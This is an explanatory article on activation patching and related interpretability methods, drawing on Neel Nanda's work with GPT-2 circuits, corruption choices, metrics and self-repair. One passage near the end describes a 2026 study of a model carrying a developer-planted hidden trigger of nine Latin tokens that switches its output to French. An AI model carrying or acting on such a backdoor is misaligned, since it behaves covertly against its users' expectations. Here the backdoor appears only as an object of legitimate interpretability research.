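# Neel Nanda's work on activation patching and attribution patching

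## How activation patching works

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, stores an internal value from that run, inserts it into a run on a different prompt, and measures how much the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. Neel Nanda, a researcher in that field, did not invent activation patching, but between 2022 and 2024 Nanda and several co-authors worked out how to run it, interpret its results and approximate it with less computation.

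Activation patching addresses the difficulty of isolating one circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce one behaviour, when a single prompt activates many. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied language model from OpenAI, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) lists some of the circuits that IOI probably involves: circuits that detect English text, assemble a name from several word pieces, raise the score of any name already in the sentence, register John as two to three times as common as Mary, and determine that the next word should be a name. If a researcher simply deletes a component and the answer gets worse, the deletion may have disrupted any of these circuits.

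Using a second prompt that differs in only one detail, such as who hands over the bag, removes most of the ambiguity. The circuits for English, for grammar and for predicting that a name comes next behave nearly the same on both prompts, so moving their activations from one run to the other changes almost nothing. Only the activations that depend on the altered detail can shift the answer. However, the comparison cannot explain what the model does the same way on both prompts. This pair can help explain how the model picks Mary over John, but not how it predicts that a name comes next.

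### The parts that researchers patch

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps separately at each token position. Each of the model's twelve layers contains an attention layer and then an MLP layer, and both read the residual stream and add their output to it. Later layers can access what earlier layers computed only through the stream, so it is a natural place to intervene.

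Attention layers move information between positions. Each one in GPT-2 Small has twelve attention heads working in parallel. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* divides a head's work into two parts. The first determines where to move information, and the second determines what information to move. In the first part, the head computes a query vector and a key vector at every position. It takes the dot product of each position's query with the key at that position and at every earlier one, and a softmax function converts these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one for each query. In the second part, the head computes a value vector at every position, averages the values using the attention weights, and adds a linear transformation of the result to the residual stream at the query's position. Because each head in this model uses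 only the current and earlier positions, a token cannot affect anything that comes before it in the sentence.

MLP layers process information within one position. In GPT-2 Small, each has 3,072 neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a vector scaled by the result back to the stream. After the last layer, a linear map converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

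Any of these parts can be a component, meaning something whose output a researcher can replace. A component's activation is the value it produces on a particular input.

### Three runs on one pair of prompts

Nanda's worked example uses the sentence above as the clean prompt, the input that shows the behaviour. The corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", for which the right answer is "John". The two prompts differ in one token, the second mention of the subject. Nanda measures the behaviour by the logit difference, which in every run is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". This is positive for the clean prompt and negative for the corrupted one. A component that raises both logits equally has no effect on the measure.

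Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the clean prompt and stores the activations of all the components of interest.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds in the corrupted prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the activation of one component with its stored clean value. Every later layer then computes as usual on the altered input.

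If the patched run's output moves towards "Mary", the patched activation carried information that separates the two prompts, and the rest of the model used it. The researcher then repeats the patched run for each of the model's other components in turn.

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, as here, is called denoising and is used to find activations that restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find those that break the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions are not symmetric and provide different evidence.

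Raw logit differences are hard to compare across prompts, so Zhang and Nanda rescale them. Writing LD for logit difference, the normalised patching effect is

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The patch has closed 3 of the 6 points between the corrupted and clean runs, so its effect is 0.5, and the model now has no preference between the names. An effect of 0 means that the patch didn't change the logit difference, and an effect of 1 means that it fully restored the clean value. Most effects fall between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside that range. If a patch lowered the logit difference from −3 to −3.6, the effect would be −0.1, a sign that the component works against the correct answer.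 The size of the effect, and sometimes which components stand out, depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt and which metric they use.

Nanda first patched the whole residual stream, one layer and one position at a time. The sentence has 14 tokens and the model has 12 layers, so the sweep needs 168 patched runs per pair of prompts. Finer sweeps over heads or neurons in large models need a great deal of compute. In the early layers, only a patch at the second subject token restores the answer "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect fades at that token and appears at the last token, "to", where it stays through the final layer.

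Part of this pattern was inevitable, because the two runs differ only at the second subject token before the first layer, and the model reads its prediction only from the last token after the final layer. The sweep adds that the information moves directly from one token to the other, and that this takes about two layers when it could have been spread over all twelve. The sweep shows where the information about the second subject is, but not what the model does with it along the way. The same pattern would appear whether the heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on a finding that John is a duplicate or pass on only the name "John", with a later head working out that it should avoid that name.

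Results from a single pair of prompts can also reflect quirks of that pair. GPT-2 Small has a fixed bias favouring "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, a third of the typical logit difference of 3. Nanda corrects for this by running each pair in both directions, swapping the clean and corrupted prompts, so the bias cancels in the average. The accompanying demonstration uses eight prompts in total, and Nanda recommends using many more.

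### The circuit behind indirect object identification

IOI became the standard test case because researchers already had a detailed account of how GPT-2 Small does it. For *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. They then worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a variant that patches one component's output only as it enters one chosen later component. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so there was no correct indirect object.

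Their circuit contains 26 attention heads, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Researchers label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

The procedure starts at the second "John". Two duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Two induction heads also signal that the name is a repeat, but they use a different mechanism. In general, induction heads continue repeated text. If B followed A earlier, they attend to B when A appears again. Here they attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, using information that earlier heads copied from each token to the next.

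Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for subject) then move the signal to the end of the sentence. They attend from the last token to the second "John", and their output changes the queries of later heads so that these attend less to "John". Their layers match the handover in Nanda's sweep. Three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend from the last token to the names in the sentence and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Because the S-inhibition heads reduce attention to "John", that name is mostly "Mary". To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated each head's output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five logits in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

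Two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names as the ordinary name movers do but lower the names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging prevents large losses when the model is wrong. When an experimenter disables the ordinary name movers, backup name movers partly take over their role.

Later studies often judge a patching method by whether it finds these heads again, so it matters how good the original account is. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the remaining heads reach 87% of the full model's logit difference. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks that the two still agree. They did for randomly chosen sets of heads and for whole classes. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets that would make the two disagree, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit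 difference. The list of heads is a good reference, but a method that flags a head outside it is not necessarily wrong.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses IOI in GPT-2 Small, partly because a single-token answer is easy to score. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%, well below the 99.3% above. The most likely reason is a stricter standard. Wang and colleagues only checked whether the model ranked the correct name above the other name, and a model can do that while ranking a third word first.

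### Origins and authorship

The idea of replacing an intermediate variable to see how much of an effect passes through it comes from causal mediation analysis in statistics. The earliest application to language models that Nanda knows of is by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse washed" and "The doctor washed", and measured how much individual heads and layers contributed to the model's choice between "her" and "his". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied factual recall with a version they called causal tracing. They corrupted the subject of a sentence with random noise, restored clean activations, and concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve the fact at the subject's last token. Later that year, Wang and colleagues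 introduced path patching and described the IOI circuit.

Nanda's part began at the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2022, with a project to make patching faster. Nanda credits Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability there, with helping to spark the idea and suggesting gradient-based approximations, and also credits Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume, then on the same team. By February 2023, when the podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed Nanda, Nanda no longer worked at Anthropic and was doing independent research. The write-up, finished in Nanda's own time, named the technique attribution patching. Heimersheim and Nanda date the write-up to 2023, while Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, date it to 2022. An excerpt on how to interpret patching in general, *How to Think About Activation Patching* (2023), appeared on the forum LessWrong on 4 June 2023.

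The three papers that followed had different divisions of labour. Fred Zhang, of UC Berkeley, studied corruption methods and metrics during an internship at Google. Nanda, still listed as independent, was his only co-author. Their paper came out in September 2023 and was published at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024. Google DeepMind released *AtP\**, which tests attribution patching and fixes two of its faults, in March 2024. János Kramár led that research and Tom Lieberum was a core contributor, while Nanda and Rohin Shah advised. Stefan Heimersheim and Nanda based their 2024 guide on their experience with the method, and it offers practical advice and small worked examples rather than a new systematic experiment.

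## How the corrupted prompt and the metric change the result

Before running a patch, a researcher has to choose how to corrupt the prompt and how to score the output. Studies up to 2023 made these choices differently, with little agreement on which were best. Zhang and Nanda compared the common options and found that the choice can change which parts of a model appear important.

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt a prompt. Gaussian noising, which Meng and colleagues introduced with causal tracing, leaves the text unchanged and adds random noise to the key tokens' embeddings (the vectors that start the residual stream). Symmetric token replacement swaps the key tokens for the same number of similar tokens, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Noising is convenient because it works on any prompt. Replacement needs a matching prompt for each original, but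 the corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence with its own definite answer, in this case "Rome".

### Gaussian noising against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda's first comparison used factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of". The prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. They corrupted the subject, then restored the clean outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at the subject's last token. They repeated this with five-layer windows throughout the model.

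With noise, the patching effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which fits Meng and colleagues' conclusion that MLP layers in this region retrieve the fact. With replacement, the peak almost disappeared. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, regardless of the metric.

Noise sometimes produces less concentrated effects than replacement, though Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory. They patched MLP layers in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on simple arithmetic. Replacement concentrated the effects up to four times more strongly than noise for addition and subtraction, but the two methods nearly matched for multiplication. Noise therefore has no constant bias that a researcher could correct for.

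The second comparison used IOI in GPT-2 Small, with 500 prompts. Zhang and Nanda either added noise to the second "John" or replaced it with "Mary", then patched each attention head in turn. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
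| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

With logit difference, the two methods disagree only about head 3.0, a duplicate token head. They disagree more with the other metrics, where noise misses the name mover 9.9 and the S-inhibition head 8.10. All the detected heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, but no combination of method and metric finds more than eight of its 26 heads, and all six combinations miss the name movers 9.6 and 10.0. A sweep over single heads is a starting point for finding a circuit, but finding the rest requires path patching and manual inspection.

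Two further tasks gave similar results. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 Small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. Replacement found mostly heads that earlier studies had also found, while noise gave messier results. With logit difference as the metric, each method flagged five helpful heads, three of them shared, so Zhang and Nanda overstate the difference when they describe the two sets as mostly disjoint. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, every combination of corruption and metric flagged heads 3.0 and 3.6, which usually had the largest effects. The choice of method seems to matter most for components with moderate effects.

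### Why noise might mislead

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model off distribution, into internal states unlike any that occurred in training. The noise would then remove more than the information under study, and a patch might fail because other parts of the model no longer work.

One example is head 0.10, which behaves much like the duplicate token heads. It helps with the task on clean prompts, but it scores as harmful on two of the metrics when noise is added. Its attention from the second "John" to the first largely disappears in the noised run, probably because a head in the first layer receives the noised embedding directly.

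The name movers also behave differently under the two corruptions. On clean prompts, they give the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Replacement preserves this pattern but swaps the two names. Under noise, they split their attention between the correct name (0.26) and the other name (0.21). Zhang and Nanda read the split as a sign of a broken mechanism, but a working one might also divide its attention if it lacked the information about which name was repeated.

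In a further experiment that separates these readings better, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Under replacement, the normalised logit difference rose to 1.04, slightly more than full recovery. Under noise, it reached only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to its clean pattern. If noise had hidden only the identity of the repeated name, this patch should have repaired most of the damage. The noise corrupted something else too, although Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and it comes from one circuit in one small model.

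Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting the prompt by replacing tokens whenever possible, and using noise only when no suitable replacement of equal length exists. Heimersheim and Nanda also object to noise because its success depends heavily on the noise level. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing for a patch to restore.

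### Choosing a metric

Probability is an intuitive way to score a patch, but it distorts the size of effects. In a choice between two tokens, the probability of the correct one depends on the logit difference $d$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose a component adds 2 to $d$. If the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.27, this raises it to 0.73, but if it starts at 0.002, this raises it only to about 0.015. The component contributes the same amount in both cases, and the probability changes by different amounts only because the starting points differ. Logits suit a transformer better than probabilities because they are very nearly the sum of the components' contributions.

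Using probability as the metric can also hide harmful components. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original answer "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03. Probability can't go below zero, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the detection threshold for harmful heads, two standard deviations below the mean, was −0.027. Head 11.10, a negative name mover, scored −0.022 and was not detected. When they corrupted the prompt with noise instead, the answer's probability was 0.13, which could fall further, and the head was detected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and both negative name movers were missed using probability but detected using logit difference.

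Log probability removes much of the distortion at the low end. In the example above, the rise from 0.002 to 0.015 adds about 2 to the log probability. But once the model strongly favours the right answer, further gains in that answer's logit barely change it. Log probability also doesn't distinguish a component that favours "Mary" over "John" from one that raises the logits of all names, whereas logit difference cancels out the general increase.

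Accuracy measures only whether the right answer ranks first. If the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3 and four heads each add 1, no single patch changes the answer, so all four heads score zero. If three are already patched, patching the fourth changes the answer, and that head appears responsible for the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against such metrics in exploratory sweeps, though they accept them for checking a finished hypothesis.

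KL divergence compares the patched run's full next-token distribution with the clean run's. It measures any departure from clean behaviour, harmful or helpful, including changes unrelated to the task. Zhang and Nanda consider it reasonable for finding circuits but generally prefer logit difference.

Their preference weakens Meng and colleagues' case that factual recall happens at the subject's last token. With replacement, Zhang and Nanda found that the MLP effects at that token totalled 4.33 times those at the subject's middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect under logit difference.

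Logit difference also has a weakness on symmetric prompts such as the IOI pair. A patch that moves the difference from −3 to 0, halfway to the clean value of 3, scores 0.5. A patch that breaks the prediction and leaves every token with the same logit also moves the difference to 0, so it seems to recover half of the behaviour even though it supplies no information about Mary.

Nanda contrasts this with a patch from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". If the logit for "Paris" rises a lot, the patch has probably carried real information, because Paris is one of many cities and general damage would be unlikely to favour it. Log probability alone could still mislead. In an extreme case where "Rome" has a logit of 100 and every other token has 0, a patch that cuts "Rome" to 0 raises the log probability of "Paris" from about −100 to about −11, although the logit for "Paris" has not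 changed. Nanda suggests measuring the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Berlin", which would stay at 0 here.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the separate logits or log probabilities behind any logit difference, and computing several metrics, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run. Where the metrics disagree, they trust logit difference most. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, uses the normalised logit difference and also counts how often a patch flips the answer. To guard against destructive patches, it accepts a flip only if the two candidate answers together keep a probability of at least 0.30.

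### Which tokens to corrupt and how many layers to patch

Whether the IOI experiment missed name movers depended on which token Zhang and Nanda corrupted. They repeated the sweep, leaving the second "John" alone and corrupting the two names in the first clause, either with noise or by substituting unrelated names. Five of the six combinations of corruption and metric now detected all three name movers. The exception, substitution scored by probability, detected only head 9.9. None of the six detected the S-inhibition heads, which had stood out in the earlier sweep.

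Each corruption traces different information. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" alters both the correct answer and its position in the sentence. Changing the first two names alters the names but keeps the positions, so the patch highlights heads that handle the names' values. Heimersheim and Nanda list finer variations, such as "Mary and John ... Mary", where the answer is "John" but is still the second name in the sentence, as in the clean prompt. A component that tracks only position would therefore have much the same activation on both prompts, and patching it would do little. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several choices of token wherever the task allows.

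The number of layers patched at once also affects the result. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers together because restoring single layers had small effects. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer separately and summing the effects over the same window. Using noise to corrupt the prompt and probability as the metric, as Meng and colleagues did, they found that the peak effect of joint patching was 1.40 times that of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

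The excess may arise because a joint patch stops corrupted information from passing between the layers in the window, or because the layers together compute something that none can compute alone. Either way, the result applies to the whole window, so a peak centred on layer 16 doesn't show that layer 16 stores the fact. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the effects are too small to see.

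### Optimal ablation

Some behaviours have no natural corrupted prompt. In 2024, Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed replacing a component's activation with a constant, chosen so that the model performs as well as possible without the original value. If $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on input $x$, and $M_A(x, a)$ is its output when component $A$ has the value $a$, the constant is

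$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $L$ measures how far the two outputs differ. The researcher finds $a^*$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's average activation.

Li and Janson argue that an ordinary replacement deletes the component's information about the input and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. A zero or an activation from a random prompt can give later components a signal that conflicts with the rest of the run. The optimal constant minimizes spoofing. It also gives the smallest loss of any replacement that ignores the input, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from different constants, and that average can't be lower than the smallest of them.

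On IOI, the loss from optimal ablation for the median component was 11.1% of the loss from setting the activation to zero and 33.0% of the loss from using the mean, so most of the apparent importance under those two methods came from spoofing. It was 88.9% of the loss from using activations from a prompt with different names, and that method ranked components similarly to optimal ablation, with a correlation of 0.907. This supports Zhang and Nanda's advice, since a well-matched prompt seems to avoid most of the spoofing without any training.

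Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with a trained constant in place of noise on the subject. For windows of five attention layers at the last token, the highest recovery was 42.6% with the constant and 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The higher peak is partly a result of the method, because they trained the constant for each patch to bring the patched run as close as possible to the right answer. The lower values elsewhere are better evidence that the method separates important layers from unimportant ones.

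Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared the replacement values directly in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They searched for circuits with a fast approximation to patching and measured how far each circuit's behaviour departed from the full model's, with 0 as the best score. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, matched prompts scored 0.03, mean activations 0.29 and optimal constants 0.30. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B the three scores were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 respectively.

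The comparison favours matched prompts, because Mueller and colleagues also used matched prompts to evaluate the circuits. They also trained the constants beforehand, while Li and Janson train them together with the circuit. In a model built to contain a known circuit, where the score did not depend on any replacement, matched prompts did slightly worse, scoring 0.73 against 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimal constants, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Optimal ablation also became too slow to run on the larger models in the benchmark.

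### Tests on larger models

Zhang and Nanda's largest model had 6 billion parameters. Later tests use models of up to 8 billion, and the most direct one concerns noise. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose developers had planted a hidden trigger, nine Latin tokens that switch its output from English to French. They corrupted the trigger with either Gaussian noise or the embeddings of common English words, and compared the two methods on 30 prompts.

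Noise made the model produce degenerate text, such as repeated characters and HTML tags, in 6 of 10 cases. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last token in layer 3, recovery was 1% under noise and 47% under word replacement. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. They conclude that noise distorts the numbers but leaves the structure of the circuit intact. That holds for the later layers, but they say the model begins to assemble the trigger at layer 3, where the results differ widely, so the account of that stage depends on the method. Noise gave the lower figure here, whereas it gave the higher peak in GPT-2 XL.

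The choice of metric has had less direct testing at this scale. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a metric based on an internal vector in Llama-3.1 8B and found nearly identical maps of important heads and neurons. The comparison used one task, "English Capital", which is about capital letters or cities, and it doesn't show how probability compares with logit difference. Mueller and colleagues adopted logit difference on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, while noting that no metric is perfect. Researchers still corrupt prompts in different ways. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) scores its patches by logit difference but still corrupts the subject with Gaussian noise.

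Token replacement doesn't fully remove the off-distribution problem. Both prompts may be natural, but the patched run combines an activation from one with the context of the other, a mixture the model might never produce on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found off-distribution representations across a wide range of intervention methods, and showed that they can be harmless or can change what the experiment appears to reveal. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. This is another reason to choose prompts that differ as little as possible.

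## What a patching result does and does not show

Even with well-matched prompts and a suitable metric, the meaning of a patching effect depends on the direction of the patch, and a result in one direction does not imply the same result in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour in the corrupted run, while noising tests whether that activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour in the clean run.

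### Sufficient and necessary activations

Consider three components, A, B and C, of which only C affects the output directly. Suppose C gives the right answer only if A and B are both clean (C = A AND B). In the corrupted run, denoising just A or just B does nothing because the other is still corrupted, but denoising C restores the answer. In the clean run, noising any one of the three makes the answer wrong.

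Now suppose that C needs only one clean input (C = A OR B). Denoising any one of A, B or C restores the answer. Noising C breaks the answer, but noising A or B alone does not, because the other still supplies a clean input.

| Circuit | Denoising finds | Noising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C | A, B, C |
| C = A OR B | A, B, C | C |

In a transformer, a head that depends on an earlier head can behave like an AND gate, and redundant heads behave like an OR gate. A researcher who patches in only one direction could miss two of the three components. Patching the two missed components together would reveal them with either gate, but GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 possible pairs.

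Sufficiency also depends on what the corrupted prompt leaves intact. In the IOI example, a patch at the last token can restore "Mary" because both names are still in the corrupted sentence for the name movers to copy. The same patch would fail in a sentence about two other people, because it supplies information about which name to avoid but not the names themselves.

### A cross-section of the circuit

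Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate a further difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Only two components of the model matter in this example. A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer detects the combination of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize".

If the corrupted prompts are random English words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary, but denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output gives the neuron only "Nobel", and restoring the embedding of "Peace" gives it only "Peace". The neuron's stored activation comes from a clean run in which it received both words, so it already reflects the effects of the earlier components.

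A successful denoising patch identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of activations that together carry all the necessary information at some stage. It doesn't show that earlier components are unimportant, or that the patched component did the whole computation.

Different corrupted prompts can separate the parts. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", "Peace" is already in place, so denoising the head is enough. If it replaces only "Peace", the head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so patching it changes nothing.

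### Testing connections and whole circuits

Path patching can show how components interact. Suppose patching either A or B changes the output of a later component, C. A might affect C only through B, which is mediation. Or A might affect C directly while B also receives A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal, which is amplification. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases, because every later component receives the new value of A. With path patching from A to C, B still receives A's original value. If C still changes, A affects it directly.

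In the Nobel circuit, denoising the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the answer. A researcher who noises the other paths instead must leave both of these and the path from the head to the neuron clean to preserve the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish these exploratory experiments, which generate a hypothesis, from confirmatory ones, which test it. Exploratory sweeps usually patch one component at a time, using prompts that differ only in narrow ways. In a confirmatory test, a researcher noises everything outside the proposed circuit at once and checks whether the model still shows the behaviour. This test needs a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles.

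Passing the test shows that the circuit is sufficient on those prompts, but not that it is the smallest sufficient circuit, since it would still pass with useless heads added. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest weighing the performance recovered against the circuit's size. Recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

Negative components can make this score misleading. Suppose four heads each add 2 to the logit difference and two negative heads each subtract 2, for a total of 4. A proposed circuit with two of the helpful heads also reaches 4, so it appears to explain all of the model's performance even though it omits four of the six heads. Adding a third helpful head would raise the score to 150%.

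One remedy, which Heimersheim and Nanda credit to Conmy and colleagues, is to score circuits by KL divergence, which does not reward overshooting. However, KL divergence is also sensitive to changes unrelated to the task, and it can still miss omissions whose effects cancel exactly. Heimersheim and Nanda regard the problem as unsolved.

### Self-repair

When an experimenter disables the name movers in IOI, backup heads partly take over, as in an OR gate. Wang and colleagues suspected that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

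McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual recall prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then measured how later layers changed their contributions to the logit of the model's top answer. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of the recovery came from later attention layers contributing more, and the rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit and now lowered it less.

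Heimersheim and Nanda use this figure to argue that backup behaviour weakens a patching result but usually doesn't hide it. If a component adds $X$ to the logit and later components restore $0.7X$, noising it still shows an effect of $0.3X$. But the 70% is an average for whole layers of one model on one type of prompt.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether it holds for individual heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

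$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit but removing its contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda measured this on a million tokens of training text in Pythia-1B, an open model, and repeated the experiment in other model families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, usually incomplete, but the amount varied too much between heads and between tokens to fit a uniform 70% rule. On some tokens the repair was larger than the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For many heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the logit change. Some of these heads had large direct effects, which suggests that the model may compensate for their loss almost completely.

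Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from backup components. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head's output often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as rough. Some repair also comes from a small number of neurons that partly cancel the head's output and have less to cancel when that output is removed.

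The main practical risk is missing a component that matters. Rushing and Nanda expect the most important components to still show up, because a few components have far larger effects than the rest, but borderline ones could fall on the wrong side of a threshold. They suggest not replacing activations with zeros, which changes the size of the residual stream most, and either holding the LayerNorm scale fixed or using path patching.

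Layers may also cancel one another without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. A patch to one layer can therefore have a smaller effect on the output than the layer's own contribution suggests. GPT-2 did not show the pattern, so experiments on it may be a poor guide to how much later layers compensate in newer models.

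### Patching a direction inside an activation

A component may carry several pieces of information, each along a different direction in its activation. Researchers can patch one direction and leave the rest unchanged. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation in the current run, $\mathbf{h}'$ the activation from the other run and $\mathbf{v}$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h} + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

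Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can create a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies a number $x$ to its output. The units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first varies with $x$ but has no effect. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0, so it is dormant.

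We now patch an equal mixture of the first two units, copying from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the formula splits this difference between the two units, adding 2 to each. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The mixture therefore appears to be where the network stores its input, although neither unit normally contributes to the output.

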